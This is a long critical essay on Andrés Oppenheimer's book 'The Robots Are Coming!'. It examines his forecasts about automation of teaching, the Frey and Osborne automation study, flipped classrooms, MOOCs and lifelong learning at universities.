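# Andrés Oppenheimer on teachers, online learning and the automation of education

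## Oppenheimer, his book and the forecast behind it

Andrés Oppenheimer is an Argentine-born journalist, a longtime columnist for the Miami Herald and the host of *Oppenheimer Presenta* on CNN en Español. His book *¡Sálvese quien pueda!* (2018), published in English as *The Robots Are Coming!* (2019), is about what robots and artificial intelligence will do to people's jobs. The Spanish title is the cry on a sinking ship, roughly "every man for himself". Oppenheimer worries about technological unemployment, the loss of paid work to machines and software. In a chapter on education, he argues that machines will take over explaining facts and methods, and that teachers will stay on as motivators, advisers and moral guides.

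### A political columnist among the futurologists

Oppenheimer made his name in political reporting. He belonged to the Miami Herald team that shared a Pulitzer Prize in 1987 for uncovering the Iran-Contra affair, the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran and its funding of Nicaraguan rebels. He still writes mostly about politics. His columns on the Miami Herald's *Andres Oppenheimer* page for late 2025 and early 2026 are mainly about Donald Trump, Venezuela and Cuba, with an occasional one on schools or reading. The paper published his *Trump dollar bills, Bibles, airports* in April 2026. In October 2026, *Andrés Oppenheimer*, in the magazine Americas Quarterly, described him as an author, international columnist and CNN en Español anchor with a forthcoming book on Latin America's future.

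Oppenheimer says in the prologue that he travels to research centres, interviews the people he considers the leading authorities, and then draws his own conclusions, as he did for earlier books on education and innovation. For this book he began at Oxford and went on to Silicon Valley, New York, Japan, South Korea, Israel and several countries in Europe and Latin America. The book is reportage, with no survey or model of its own, so its forecasts depend on the judgment of the people who supplied them.

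Some of the people Oppenheimer interviewed had something to sell. His source on robot teachers was the technology chief of Hanson Robotics, a company that makes one. Peter Diamandis, another of his authorities on schooling, co-founded Singularity University, a Silicon Valley organisation whose business is teaching executives about fast-moving technology. The publisher's page for the English edition, *The Robots Are Coming!*, carries endorsements from Diamandis and from Carl Benedikt Frey, one of the two Oxford researchers whose forecast opens the book. These ties don't make the interviewees wrong, but they are a reason to look for the places where Oppenheimer checked a claim himself.

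He does so in Japan, in one of the better scenes in the book. He booked a room near Tokyo in a hotel of the Henna chain, advertised as the first in the world staffed by robots. Two mechanical dinosaurs in green hats stood at the reception desk. One of them talked him through choosing a language and scanning his passport on a tablet. When Oppenheimer asked its name, it growled. He asked again and it growled for longer. The machine could handle check-in, which follows a fixed script, but not a question outside that script. He tells this as comedy, but it is also a small piece of evidence about which parts of a job machines could do in the late 2010s.

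### One trade at a time

The book has ten chapters, according to *Síntesis. ¡Sálvese quien pueda!*, a Spanish summary by the State of Mexico's basic-education office, the Subsecretaría de Educación Básica. The first chapter covers the general question, and the next eight cover, in order: journalists; restaurants and shops; bankers; lawyers, accountants and insurers; doctors; teachers; factory and transport workers; and actors, musicians and athletes. The last covers the jobs of the future. The chapter on teachers, chapter 7, is titled "¡Edúquese quien pueda! El futuro de los docentes" (roughly, "Educate yourself if you can! The future of teachers"). The English edition, translated by Ezra E. Fitz, also gives each group of professions its own chapter, according to a review by the American news site Inside Higher Ed.

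The design makes the book easy to read but limits how far it can go into any one trade. The same reviewer enjoyed the breadth but wanted "a more nuanced and complex analysis" from the education chapter. More importantly here, grouping teachers with cashiers, truck drivers and bank clerks suggests that the same forecast applies to all of them, while the Oxford study does not treat all occupations alike.

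### What the Oxford study measured

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated how susceptible each of 702 occupations was to computerisation. Frey, a Swedish economist with a doctorate in economic history, told Oppenheimer that he had wanted to find out whether Silicon Valley's optimism about technology was justified. For the technical side he went to Michael Osborne, an engineer who worked on robotics and machine learning.

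They first labelled 70 occupations by hand, 35 as hard to automate and 35 as easy. They then gave these examples to a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that learns from labelled cases and assumes that similar cases usually belong to the same class. Finally, they ran the classifier over the full list of occupations. It gave each one a probability of being easy to automate, which was higher the more the job resembled those they had labelled easy. Adding up the workers in the high-risk occupations produced the famous estimate that about 47% of total US employment was at risk.

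The hand labels cover about a tenth of the list, and the other 632 scores are extrapolated from them. The labels record what two researchers and their advisers thought machines could do in 2013. The 47% is a share of workers rather than of job titles, so a few very large occupations can change it considerably. "At risk" means susceptible to automation. A score of 97% for cashiers does not mean that 97 of every 100 cashiers will lose their jobs, nor does it indicate when a shop will find a machine cheaper than a person.

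Oppenheimer is imprecise about this last point. His prologue opens with the careful claim that 47% of US jobs are at risk of being replaced over the next fifteen or twenty years. Three pages later, he describes the same study as forecasting that 47% of current jobs "will disappear", and most of the book's alarm comes from this second claim. The English edition repeats the mistake.

Oppenheimer argues that the forecast should be taken seriously partly because computing power compounds. He cites Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months, which would make computers roughly a hundred times as powerful in a decade. The arithmetic is right, since ten years contain between six and seven doublings. But how many jobs a hundredfold gain would take over depends on what the jobs consist of, and for that he needs the ranking.

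### Waiters, clerks and teachers

The top of the ranking, as Oppenheimer reports it, looks like this:

| Probability of automation | Occupations he names |
|---|---|
| 99% | Telemarketers, insurance sellers, auditors, librarians, customs agents |
| 98% | Administrative clerks, bank staff who process loans, insurance inspectors, sports referees |
| Up to 97% | Telephone operators, shop assistants, estate agents, cashiers, receptionists, waiters |
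| 96% | Cooks, secretaries, hotel concierges, taxi and truck drivers, tour guides, butchers, paralegals, accountants |

The result for waiters surprised Oppenheimer, as it had the researchers. Osborne told him that he and Frey had put waitresses among their 35 examples of safe jobs because they thought personal contact was essential to the work. The classifier still rated the job as easy to automate. Its result can differ from a label because it treats each label as evidence and weighs it against every other example. If the data on waitressing resemble the data on many jobs labelled easy to automate, one contrary label will not change the result. Osborne concluded that he and Frey had been wrong and that the work is routine.

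The high score for waiters may instead reflect thin data, because a classifier uses only the recorded characteristics of an occupation. If those leave out much of what diners value in a waiter, the researchers' first judgement may have been the better one. When Oppenheimer asked how waiters could be on the list at all, the researchers told him that it was already happening, and his book cites American chains such as McDonald's and Panera, where customers order and pay on tablets. That is good evidence about taking orders, but weaker evidence about the rest of the job. Oppenheimer also asked how a machine would cope with a customer who wants to swap one dish for another. Frey and Osborne answered that common jobs had vanished before, as most farm work did, but this didn't explain how a machine would handle the request.

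None of these groups includes a teaching job. The closest is librarian, at 99%. When Oppenheimer asked for a general rule, Osborne replied that the probability of automation is very closely tied to the skill or education a job demands, and that the least qualified run the greatest risk of complete replacement. Teaching in a school or university normally requires a degree, often more than one, so Osborne's rule puts teachers towards the safe end of the list. The book also cites the economists Maarten Goos and Alan Manning, who argued in 2003 that jobs in the middle would disappear while those of the most and least educated would remain. They agree with Osborne about the most educated workers but disagree about the least educated.

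This is awkward for a book that gives teachers a chapter among the threatened professions. The 47% forecast worries the reader but does almost nothing to support the claim that teachers in particular are in trouble. That claim has to rest on Oppenheimer's weaker and more plausible idea that machines will take over at least some activities in every job. Anders Sandberg, a philosopher at Oxford, gave him a half-joking test for finding those activities, which is that if you can easily explain your job, a machine can do it. The test is crude for a whole occupation but more useful for the parts of a teacher's day. A lesson on adding fractions is already an explanation, so someone can record it once and replay it forever. It is much harder to write instructions for working out why a particular child has stopped trying.

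The example of waiters raises a second problem for Oppenheimer. He expects human teachers to survive because of the personal interaction in a classroom. Frey and Osborne had expected waitresses to be safe for much the same reason, but their algorithm rated the job as likely to be automated, and Oppenheimer accepts that result with little more than mild surprise. He needs to explain why human contact would protect teachers if it doesn't protect waitresses.

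### Has the forecast come true?

It is too early to judge the headline number, because fifteen to twenty years from 2013 means some time between 2028 and 2033. A forecast that jobs are susceptible to automation could also be correct even if the jobs remain. Some of the other predictions in the opening chapter had earlier dates. Oppenheimer quotes a Forbes headline in which the research firm Forrester expected AI-driven automation to eliminate 9% of US jobs in 2018 alone. By the time the English edition came out, 2018 was over, and Oppenheimer had added a sentence telling readers not to let that year's relatively low unemployment fool them. He now wrote that the trouble might show up either in vanishing jobs or in a gradual fall in wages.

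That is reasonable, but it makes the thesis harder to test, since low unemployment no longer counts against it. I would put more weight on the historical comparison that Frey and Osborne offered when he told them the ranking seemed exaggerated. The United States had 12 million farmers in 1910 and only 700,000 a century later, even though its population had tripled, and the average standard of living rose. A very large occupation can therefore lose most of its workers without ruining the country, although that decline took a hundred years and the changes in the ranking are supposed to happen within twenty.

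### Pain first, then gains

Despite its alarm, the book ends optimistically. According to Inside Higher Ed, Oppenheimer concludes that automation will eliminate many jobs in the short run and do real harm to the people who hold them, but that higher productivity will make most people better off in the long run. According to the Mexican summary of the last chapter, he expects countries to struggle with technological unemployment for some years, then resolve it by either supporting people who cannot find work or educating them well enough to get decent jobs. He also expects people to work fewer hours at less tedious tasks and have more time for conversation, reading and music.

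In the first chapter, Oppenheimer interviews people on both sides of this argument, including pessimists such as Martin Ford, who wrote *Rise of the Robots*, and optimists such as the Venezuelan futurologist José Luis Cordeiro. The optimists' favourite example is the cash machine. When it spread in the 1980s, many people expected bank tellers to disappear, but as the Subsecretaría de Educación Básica retells it, the tellers moved on to more sophisticated work such as offering loans and mortgages. Oppenheimer imagines a very similar future for teachers, in which machines take over their routine tasks and they move on to more sophisticated ones. But the Oxford ranking now puts the probability of automation at 98% for staff who analyse and process loans, so the work the tellers moved into may be automated too, a few decades later.

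His optimism also depends on education. He expects the gap to widen between people with a solid academic training and people without one, and he thinks developing countries in Latin America and South Asia are the most exposed, contrary to the common belief that automation mainly threatens rich economies. Better schooling is therefore half of his remedy, so teachers are both among the workers under threat and the people everyone else depends on to escape it. In the last chapter he considers paying a universal basic income in return for community service. One service he suggests is for educated people to give private maths lessons to a child who has fallen behind, although three chapters earlier he includes mathematics among the subjects in which he expects technology to replace the teacher.

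## The argument that teachers become guides

Oppenheimer expects technology to replace teachers in mathematics, history and geography because he thinks a machine can explain a subject cheaply and at any hour. His chapter on teachers argues that search engines and voice assistants have already ended the teacher's role as the source of knowledge. He expects teaching machines to explain more patiently than people do and to adapt their explanations to each child. Virtual reality will show classes places and periods that no teacher can take them to. In his account, children will then learn new material at home and do their exercises in school, an arrangement known as the flipped classroom. Teachers will spend the time this frees on motivation, advice and moral formation, where he expects people to stay ahead of machines for the foreseeable future.

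### Professor Einstein

Oppenheimer's main example is Professor Einstein, a robot about 35 centimetres tall with white hair and a walrus moustache, which Hanson Robotics put on sale in early 2017 for $300. On the first day of its publicity tour, he interviewed it on CNN en Español from Miami while the robot was in New York. It recognised only familiar voices, so Andy Rifkin, Hanson's technology chief, had to repeat each question. The robot turned its head away from the camera and did not turn back. It answered one question, about what it could do, and went silent at the next. Rifkin blamed the studio's wifi, and the programme went to an advertising break.

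Oppenheimer became convinced that such machines would spread through classrooms and homes, though the robot's performance can't have been what convinced him. His reasoning starts with Google, YouTube and Siri, which hold far more information than any teacher and deliver it faster. But libraries also held more than any teacher, and children still needed someone to explain what was in them. Search engines are also most useful to pupils who already know what to ask.

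The case for a teaching machine is stronger. Rifkin's example was a child who asks what a dumpling is, hears that it contains dough, asks what dough is, and then asks where flour comes from. A teacher with a full class eventually has to stop answering, but the robot can continue. Rifkin added that if one explanation fails, the robot tries another, perhaps a picture or a story. He and Oppenheimer present this as a way to match visual and auditory learners. That psychology is doubtful, but the argument holds without it, because a second explanation can help any child who didn't understand the first.

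A machine that keeps explaining until a child understands needs a way to detect understanding. Oppenheimer expects sensors to do this from the child's tone of voice or pupil size, without constant exams. He cites no test of whether they can distinguish confusion from boredom or tiredness. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why robots could replace teachers as soon as 2027*, Rose Luckin, a professor at University College London, has proposed similar equipment, but she would send the readings to the teacher. The same sensors could therefore help human teachers as easily as replace them.

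Rifkin predicted that personal robots would reach people's homes within three to five years, or by about 2022. Few homes have a humanoid tutor today. Oppenheimer wrote more cautiously that if the Professor Einstein robot failed, some other robot, tablet or headset with artificial intelligence might succeed.

### A rainforest in a cardboard viewer

Oppenheimer visited Google's virtual reality department in Silicon Valley, where Benjamin Schrom, a former schoolteacher who managed its educational arm, Google Expeditions, handed him a cardboard viewer. Oppenheimer saw a jungle through it, then waterfalls, mountains and rivers as he turned his head. Schrom also described a biology class in which every student dissects a digital frog. Oppenheimer concluded that virtual reality would help learning at least as much as robots would, because neither a human nor a robot teacher can take a class to a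 Roman market in the second century BC.

The demonstration showed Oppenheimer how vivid the images were, but not that students learn more from them. He also cites a Stanford study in which children played with whales in virtual reality and, a week later, could not tell the false memory from a real one. He worries that propagandists could use this to give children a false memory of an attack by some ethnic group. That risk is a good reason to keep an adult in charge of the headsets. Schrom himself said the viewer gives teachers superpowers, so this part of the argument gives less support than the others to the claim that machines will take over explaining facts and methods.

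### A flipped lesson on percentages

Oppenheimer's case for the flipped classroom is mainly about fairness. When students do exercises at home, those with educated parents get help that poorer students often don't, so the poorer students fall behind and may drop out. If students do the exercises at school instead, they all have a teacher there to help with the hard part. He takes the model from Salman Khan, whose Khan Academy publishes free video lessons, and says it is proving much more effective than the traditional one, though he cites no trial for this.

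Suppose a class of twelve-year-olds is learning percentages. A shirt costs $40 after a 20% discount, and they have to find the original price. At home, a program shows them that $40 is 80% of the original price. Some children will add 20% to $40 and answer $48. The program can show them that 20% off $48 leaves $38.40. It can then draw a bar divided into five equal parts. Four parts make up $40, so each part is worth $10 and the whole bar is worth $50. A child can replay this explanation several times without embarrassment, and by morning the teacher has a list of everyone who still answers $48.

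In class, she asks those pupils to explain their working. One thinks the 20% is a percentage of the new price. Another could have solved the problem but gave up because his sister needed the family's only laptop. The list doesn't show the difference between them, and it leaves out a third pupil, who copied the right answer from a friend and gets stuck as soon as the teacher changes the numbers. The boy's case is also a problem for the fairness argument, since a flipped classroom moves the explanation into homes that may lack a computer or a quiet room.

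| Part of the lesson | Who does it | Is it easy to explain how? |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting the method, and repeating it | Software | Yes |
| Checking answers and listing errors | Software | Yes |
| Explaining a common mistake another way | Software, then the teacher | Mostly |
| Finding out why one pupil is stuck | Teacher | No |
| Persuading a discouraged pupil to try again | Teacher | No |
| Dealing with copied homework | Teacher | The rule is, but handling the child isn't |

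The teacher in this lesson is still teaching mathematics. Khan likewise describes the job as seeing what level each student has reached and helping with the problems. The teacher needs to know percentages at least as well as before, because the pupils who come to her are the ones the standard explanation didn't help. Her role is quite different from that of the moral guide in Oppenheimer's last step. If Rifkin is right that a robot can keep finding new explanations until the child understands, the robot would take over much of the help that the flipped classroom reserves for the teacher.

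### Sandberg's rule

The last column of the table applies Sandberg's test of whether the work is easy to explain. Oppenheimer adds that anyone who can describe their work in a detailed list of mostly predictable tasks will eventually lose it to an algorithm. His claim fits the top of the table well.

Sandberg also said that a job can't be automated if it is hard to explain, but this is less reliable. Oppenheimer himself writes that algorithms learn from examples, as a baby does. Such a program doesn't need anyone to explain the task, only enough recorded cases of people doing it. Phones can recognise their owners' faces, for example, though most people can't explain how they recognise a friend's. The tasks at the bottom of the table may therefore be safe from automation only while good examples are scarce or pupils care that a person is doing them.

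A commentary from the National Education Policy Center disagrees, arguing that even receptionists and administrative assistants rely on tacit knowledge, improvisation and emotional work that a list of tasks leaves out. This argument applies better to whole jobs than to single tasks, as taking attendance illustrates. *Teachers, the Robots Are Coming. But That's Not a Bad Thing* (Bushweller, 2020) reports a survey in which 44% of the American teachers surveyed chose attendance, copying and other administrative work as duties that robots could take over to help them teach better. Attendance is among the easiest tasks to explain, but Darrell Billington, who teaches social studies in Colorado, didn't want to give it up because it is often his only face-to-face moment with a student and lets him see who looks sad.

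He was much more eager to hand over essay grading, which takes six hours for 120 students at three minutes each. But a teacher also learns how students think by reading their essays. Sandberg's rule can identify tasks that a machine could do, but it doesn't account for what else a teacher accomplishes while doing them.

### Passion, curiosity and persistence

Oppenheimer predicts that teachers will become motivators, academic advisers, spiritual guides and personal therapists. They will still teach, but they will focus on soft skills: intellectual curiosity, initiative, mental flexibility, teamwork and ethical conduct. Randall Bass, who ran Georgetown University's programme on the future of education, told him that a tireless robot tutor would be fantastic, especially for people without access to good schooling. Bass also said that education should help students become good people who make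 sound moral decisions, and he doubted that the robot Professor Einstein would help much with that.

Oppenheimer takes the details from a talk that Peter Diamandis gave at Singularity University in 2017. Diamandis was choosing a school for his small children, and most wanted one that would help them find a passion, whatever it was. His example was his friend Richard Garriott, an astronaut's son who grew up among NASA families but preferred video games, began programming them in secondary school and made a fortune. Diamandis suggested that schools use video and virtual reality to show young children as many as 500 careers, and have each child present a new passion to the class every month. His other priorities were curiosity and persistence. He also advised students to become experts in a problem, such as housing, because expertise in any one solution may go out of date.

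All of this is attractive, but it is hard to separate from knowledge. Garriott achieved something with his passion because he learned to program. An expert in the world's housing problem has to know a great deal about building, money and how people live. The chapter also praises the "democratic" schools that Yaacov Hecht set up in Israel, where the staff are called moderators. If a child there wants to be an architect, the moderator builds the mathematics lessons around architecture. This motivates the child and teaches mathematics at the same time, and the moderator has to understand both the mathematics and the child to do it.

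Machines can also help teach some soft skills. Cynthia Breazeal's group at MIT had young children play a puzzle game with a robot. Some robots expressed a "growth mindset", the belief that effort improves ability, and others were neutral. Bushweller reports that the children who played with the growth-mindset robot persisted longer. One puzzle game is a small test, but persistence is one of Diamandis's three priorities. Oppenheimer's argument is stronger for moral formation, though even there he claims only that machines will not match people in the foreseeable future.

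### What the bank tellers show

Even if Oppenheimer is right about how the role will change, schools may not employ as many teachers or pay them as well. The optimists he describes point to bank tellers, who moved on to selling loans after cash machines arrived. But according to the Subsecretaría de Educación Básica's summary of his chapter on banking, the greatest threat to bank staff is the closure of branches as customers go online. Branches stayed open when cash machines took over one of the tellers' tasks, but online banking removes the reason to visit them.

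Schools have some protection from automation because working parents need somewhere safe for young children to spend the day. An adult must supervise the children, but that adult need not be a trained teacher.

The effect on teaching jobs depends on how schools use the time that software saves. If software takes over 40% of the work at a school with 30 teachers, the school can keep all 30 and give each two-thirds more time for everything else, or it can keep 18 and do the remaining work as before. The teachers who remain become guides in both cases. Oppenheimer predicts that doctors will also become advisers. While he was researching his chapter on them, Daniel Kraft, who directed the medical programme at Singularity University, told him that software able to sort routine scans could mean fewer radiologists.

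A case from Brazil is closer to teaching. Coelho (2018), in *The Robot Take-over*, retells an account by Wolff and Almeida (2008) of a university that put a course online and stored the lessons for reuse. After two years, when the system was stable, the university dismissed three professors who, as coordinators, had helped set it up. Other employees took over their duties without a promotion or a raise. One of the three explained that the computers had by then stored the whole work routine. In this single case, the professors whose work the computers took over did not move on to something more sophisticated.

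The shortage of teachers makes mass dismissals less likely. The World Economic Forum's article cites a UNESCO estimate that the world needed 20.1 million additional school teachers and replacements for 48.6 million who would leave within 13 years. El Cronista's *¿Quién enseñará en el futuro?* gives a more recent UNESCO figure of over 40 million new teachers, 3.2 million of them in Latin America. But a ministry that can't fill its posts also has a reason to buy software and hire lower-paid adults to supervise its use. Teachers could need more training if they become personal therapists, which requires a qualification most of them lack, or less if they only keep order.

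### Seldon's ten years

Anthony Seldon, a former headmaster who was then vice-chancellor of the University of Buckingham, made a bolder forecast at the British Science Festival in September 2017. The World Economic Forum reported it as a claim that robots would replace teachers by 2027, and his university titled its own announcement *Robots will replace teachers in the next ten years, Vice-Chancellor reveals* (2017).

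He still expected schools to have teachers. In the university's account, they become "overseers" who monitor progress, lead non-academic activities and provide pastoral support. The British education magazine Tes put it more bluntly in *Machines will replace teachers within 10 years*, saying that teachers would effectively become classroom assistants who set up equipment, help when necessary and keep discipline. This role is close to that of Oppenheimer's guide, but described less flatteringly.

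They disagreed about inspiration. Asked whether machines would take over that part of teaching too, Seldon said he thought so and was "desperately sad" about it. A machine would know what excites each child and would set challenges that were neither too hard nor too easy. One could answer from Oppenheimer's text that a sense of purpose and moral principles have to come from people. That answer works for ethics but less well for interest in a subject, because Oppenheimer expects robots to make lessons more like games.

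Seldon has since moved towards Oppenheimer's position. A year after the festival he told Swift (2018), in *Rise of the machines*, that machines would do some of the teaching but this didn't mean fewer teachers. In a later interview with Sarah Tucker he said that education is about human flourishing and not just passing on knowledge. The Morning Star reported that, as head of Epsom College, he has called for teacher-led education.

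His ten years end in September 2027. So far, AI has mostly been a tool that teachers use. *Don't let AI change what it means to teach* (Nanyang Technological University, 2026) reports that 36% of teachers on average used AI, according to an international survey. However, one network of American schools has replaced its teachers with AI tutors, according to *AI wants to teach the class* (Korbey, 2026).

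### Coelho's objection

Coelho, a philosopher of education in Rio de Janeiro, asks what people must already believe about education if they can imagine a machine doing it, leaving aside whether Seldon's forecast will come true. He takes from Marx the idea that machines perform the operations workers once did with tools, and that capitalists favour machines because they reduce the need for labour. He takes from Hannah Arendt a distinction between action, which begins something nobody could have predicted, and behaviour, which follows patterns regular enough to describe with statistics. Software that learns patterns from data can only behave, but education should help newcomers to the world become capable of action. Coelho concludes that a teacher whom a machine can replace must already be behaving like a machine, and so can't educate anyone to act.

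Oppenheimer could accept much of this. He traces the ordinary classroom, with its rows of silent pupils, to eighteenth-century Prussia, where he says the king wanted obedient workers. He proposes giving the mechanical part of teaching to machines, so that teachers spend less time preparing lessons and more on each student's character and strengths. Coelho's inference is also too strong, because a machine can reach the same result as a person in a different way. Even if a recording replaces a superb lecture, the lecturer wasn't necessarily behaving mechanically.

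Coelho is more persuasive about motives. He criticises Seldon for wanting to prepare the young for "tomorrow's economy", and Oppenheimer often shares Seldon's aim. Oppenheimer says schools should produce creative people because robots are doing the routine jobs and countries need innovators, and Diamandis defends curiosity by pointing to the success of Google and Amazon. A teacher with that aim has little reason to encourage a passion that nobody will pay for. Diamandis says any passion will do, but his example is one that earned his friend hundreds of millions of dollars.

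## Online courses, universities and education reform

Oppenheimer is harsher about universities than about schools. According to the Subsecretaría de Educación Básica's summary of the end of his chapter on teachers, he argues that technology advances so fast that almost all the "hard" knowledge students acquire is useless by the time they graduate. Universities, and especially their traditional degrees, therefore risk becoming irrelevant. He sees the boom in online courses as another sign that the old model of students going to a building and sitting in classes is in crisis. He proposes that universities become centres of lifelong study.

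Julio Frenk, then president of the University of Miami, agreed with Oppenheimer that the remedy was lifelong study, and gave a speech on the subject in Mexico, *La universidad en el siglo XXI* (2017). But a university president can welcome lifelong study without believing that the campus is in crisis, because returning graduates add to enrollment at a healthy university too.

### Out of date by graduation

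The claim about useless knowledge is too strong. A computing student who learns one company's programming tools in the first year may find that employers have stopped using them by the fourth. But the student has also learned algebra, logic and how to track down a fault, which remain useful. Oppenheimer only needs the weaker claim that part of every degree goes out of date during a forty-year career. This is a good reason to keep studying, but the first degree still matters because the lasting part allows a graduate to follow the later courses.

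The Peruvian educator León Trahtemberg expects interdisciplinary careers that draw heavily on computing and biotechnology, such as digital archaeology and bioinformatics. He thinks students would take courses for one degree at several universities, and the degree would expire after about five years. An expiry date makes sense for laboratory methods and software, but less sense for the mathematics they rely on.

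### MOOCs and online degrees

The Inside Higher Ed reviewer accepts Oppenheimer's remedy but thinks he misunderstands online education. The reviewer is probably Joshua Kim, who directed digital learning initiatives at Dartmouth College's teaching centre and has reviewed other books for Inside Higher Ed in the same format. In *If You Read One Higher Ed Book This Year, Make it 'Robot-Proof'* (2018), Kim recommended *Robot-Proof*, which the reviewer of Oppenheimer ranks as the best book on this subject for people in higher education.

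The reviewer complains that Oppenheimer, like most outsiders who write about universities, confuses MOOCs with ordinary online learning. A MOOC, or massive open online course, admits anyone, and its students usually have little or no contact with a teacher. An online degree is a normal degree taught at a distance. The university selects its students, charges them tuition, assigns instructors to teach and grade them, and awards credit. Richard Levin, who has run both Yale and Coursera, the largest MOOC company, writes in *Online Learning & the Transformation of Global Higher Education* (2024) that MOOCs became famous in 2012. The confusion annoyed people in universities from the start. A blogger at the City University of New York complained in *Uneasy Equations* (2012) that MOOCs were an anomaly and hardly representative of online teaching.

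Online degrees are more likely than MOOCs to draw students away from campuses. Someone who signs up for a free course on Roman history may already have a degree, or may never have planned to get one, while someone who takes a whole degree online might otherwise have studied on campus. But students on online degrees still pay a university and still have teachers, so even rapid growth in these degrees threatens campus buildings more than university staff.

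By 2016, 58 million people had signed up for MOOCs from more than 700 universities, according to Inside Higher Ed. With about 6,850 courses on offer, that is nearly 8,500 people per course. Critics objected that few of them finished. Suppose 100,000 people sign up for a free statistics course and 5,000 complete it. A 5% completion rate would be a scandal in a degree programme, where every dropout has lost money and time, but many of the 95,000 who didn't finish this course may only have wanted a look. The 5,000 who finished are also as many as a lecturer with 100 students a year would teach in 50 years. Low completion rates don't prove that MOOCs failed, but they make sign-ups a poor measure of how many students campuses are losing.

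Oppenheimer was also late to the subject. Chance's *Teaching to, and Learning from, the Masses* (2019) recalls that the New York Times called 2012 the year of the MOOC, and that by 2014 the Chronicle of Higher Education was already writing about the year the media stopped caring. But Paul Welty, in *How leading universities are preparing the future workforce*, quotes a figure of more than 24 million enrolments in 2024 for the roughly 5,800 university courses on Coursera. One person can enrol in several courses, so this figure isn't comparable with the 58 million. It does show that one company was still attracting a great many learners to university courses twelve years after the boom began.

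MOOCs are also a useful test of Oppenheimer's larger argument about teachers, because they take over the transmission of knowledge, with one recorded professor explaining a subject to everybody. Kim wrote that they look like the poster child for technological unemployment, but he didn't think they had caused many academics' insecure, underpaid work. The Brazilian university that dismissed three professors after storing their lessons on its computers had put its own course online, which is closer to ordinary online teaching than to a MOOC.

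In Oppenheimer's defence, online and campus courses have begun to overlap. According to Fortune's *A.I. is coming for the jobs you'd least expect*, the University of Colorado Boulder put a master's degree in computer science on Coursera and required applicants to take preliminary courses there. The reviewer expects most courses to mix classroom and online teaching, so that the word "online" will disappear, as "digital" has from "digital photography". If so, the growth of online study will no longer be evidence of a crisis on campus, since campus students will be doing much of it.

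*The Human Factor* (Baum and McPherson, 2019) reports strong evidence that students with weak academic backgrounds struggle most in fully online courses, and that the gaps between richer and poorer students are larger there than in classrooms. This is a more serious problem for Oppenheimer, who worries about inequality and expects automation to hurt these students most.

### Who pays for lifelong study?

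Oppenheimer argues that universities will move from granting degrees to offering lifetime education and credentials. The reviewer calls this argument "credible" but says the book lacks an economic model for the change, beyond the executive courses that universities already sell.

Universities would find it difficult to replace income from degrees with income from short certificates. As a rough example, if a degree brings in $40,000 in tuition and a certificate brings in $2,000, a graduate would have to buy twenty certificates to match one degree, or one every two years over a forty-year career. The university would collect the degree tuition within about four years but would wait forty years to collect the same amount from certificates. It would also have to persuade the same person to enroll twenty times despite cheaper competitors. At a public university that charges no tuition, the government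 would have to decide whether to keep paying for the same person's courses.

Universities can most easily find customers for online courses among people who already have good jobs, because they or their employers can pay. According to an article published by the World Economic Forum (2015), online study held its greatest promise in executive education, continuing education and master's degrees for working professionals. A cashier who loses her job to a machine needs the course more but is less able to afford it, so lifelong study funded by fees could widen the gap that Oppenheimer wants education to close.

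Universities have not yet made lifelong learning a core part of what they do. Time's *Universities Must Reinvent Themselves for the Intelligent Age* (2026) still calls for this change, through short credentials that students can combine over the years. Oppenheimer made much the same recommendation eight years earlier.

Short, interchangeable courses may make a university easier to replace. The argument that the campus is in crisis returns in The New Yorker's *Why the Future of College Could Look Like OnlyFans* (2026), with AI in place of online courses. AI can look like a reasonable substitute once a university has standardised its curriculum and treats its students as customers. Hollis Robbins, a humanities scholar, argues in the article that once artificial general intelligence exists, the only defensible reason to keep universities open is to let students learn from the faculty. By her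 reasoning, a university should build its courses around what its own professors know. Oppenheimer, by contrast, expects what teachers know to matter less and less.

### The robotics school in Seoul

Oppenheimer's main example of vocational education is a public school in Seoul where students learn to build and maintain robots. According to the Subsecretaría de Educación Básica, the school has 455 students, 95% of them male, and is one of 79 vocational schools in the city. Large companies suggest what these schools should teach. About 35% of South Koreans choose a vocational track over an academic one when they enter upper secondary school.

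Seoul Robotics High School's *Introduction of Our School* describes a plan for students to take a job first and go to university later, while still working, through a special admission route for employees. This comes closer to a working model of lifelong study than Oppenheimer's remarks on universities do. It also partly answers the reviewer's question about money, because the government pays for tuition and dormitories at the school and students earn a wage while at university.

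It also seems at odds with his claim that technical knowledge goes out of date by graduation. The school trains students on particular circuit-design programs, microcontrollers and one manufacturer's industrial robots, and this kind of knowledge goes out of date faster than most. The plan therefore depends on graduates going back to study, and the school's introduction gives no figure for how many do. The model also reaches few girls, who make up 5% of the 455 students, or about 23.

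In *Why South Koreans are richer than Latin Americans*, a column from April 2017, Oppenheimer describes the day of Surim Kim, a 17-year-old student who made a strong impression on him. She got up at 6:30 a.m., had classes from 8:00 a.m. until 4:10 p.m. and extra classes until 8:00 p.m., then did homework until 11:00 p.m. or later, and until 1:00 a.m. several days a week. He says she studied an average of sixteen hours a day. That is about right for a weekday if it includes meals and breaks, but she studied about six hours a day at weekends, which brings the weekly average to roughly thirteen.

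Oppenheimer concludes that education has a lot to do with South Korea's wealth. He points out that only the top 5% of college graduates there can hope to become teachers, that the school year has 220 days against 180 to 200 in most of Latin America, and that South Korea registered 18,000 patents in the United States in a year when Brazil registered 320. These comparisons show that South Korea has demanding schools and produces many inventions, but not how much the schools contribute to that inventiveness. A visit to one specialised school can't establish that either.

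Education Next's *Can Disruptive Innovation Transform South Korea's Schools?* offers a different reading, that Korea arguably succeeded despite the quality of its public schools. Families desperate to escape poverty pushed their children through a system of rote learning and little discussion, and one survey found that students slept five and a half hours a night. Oppenheimer says the high rate of youth suicide may mean something is wrong, though he thinks Latin American complacency is just as bad or worse. But he also dislikes the rote learning and obedience of the Prussian classroom, so the schooling he recommends is very unlike South Korea's, even though he admires the country's results.

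### From laptops to Khan's videos

Oppenheimer had been making such comparisons for at least a decade. In *Latin American schools don't measure up* (2007), he contrasted India, where children faced admission tests from kindergarten, with Mexico and Argentina, where a student could enter the largest state universities without ever taking one. In *Latin America in denial about the quality of its schools* (2010), he recounted telling Bill Gates that many Latin Americans believed their universities were among the best in the world, and Gates looked bewildered and asked whether they seriously believed it.

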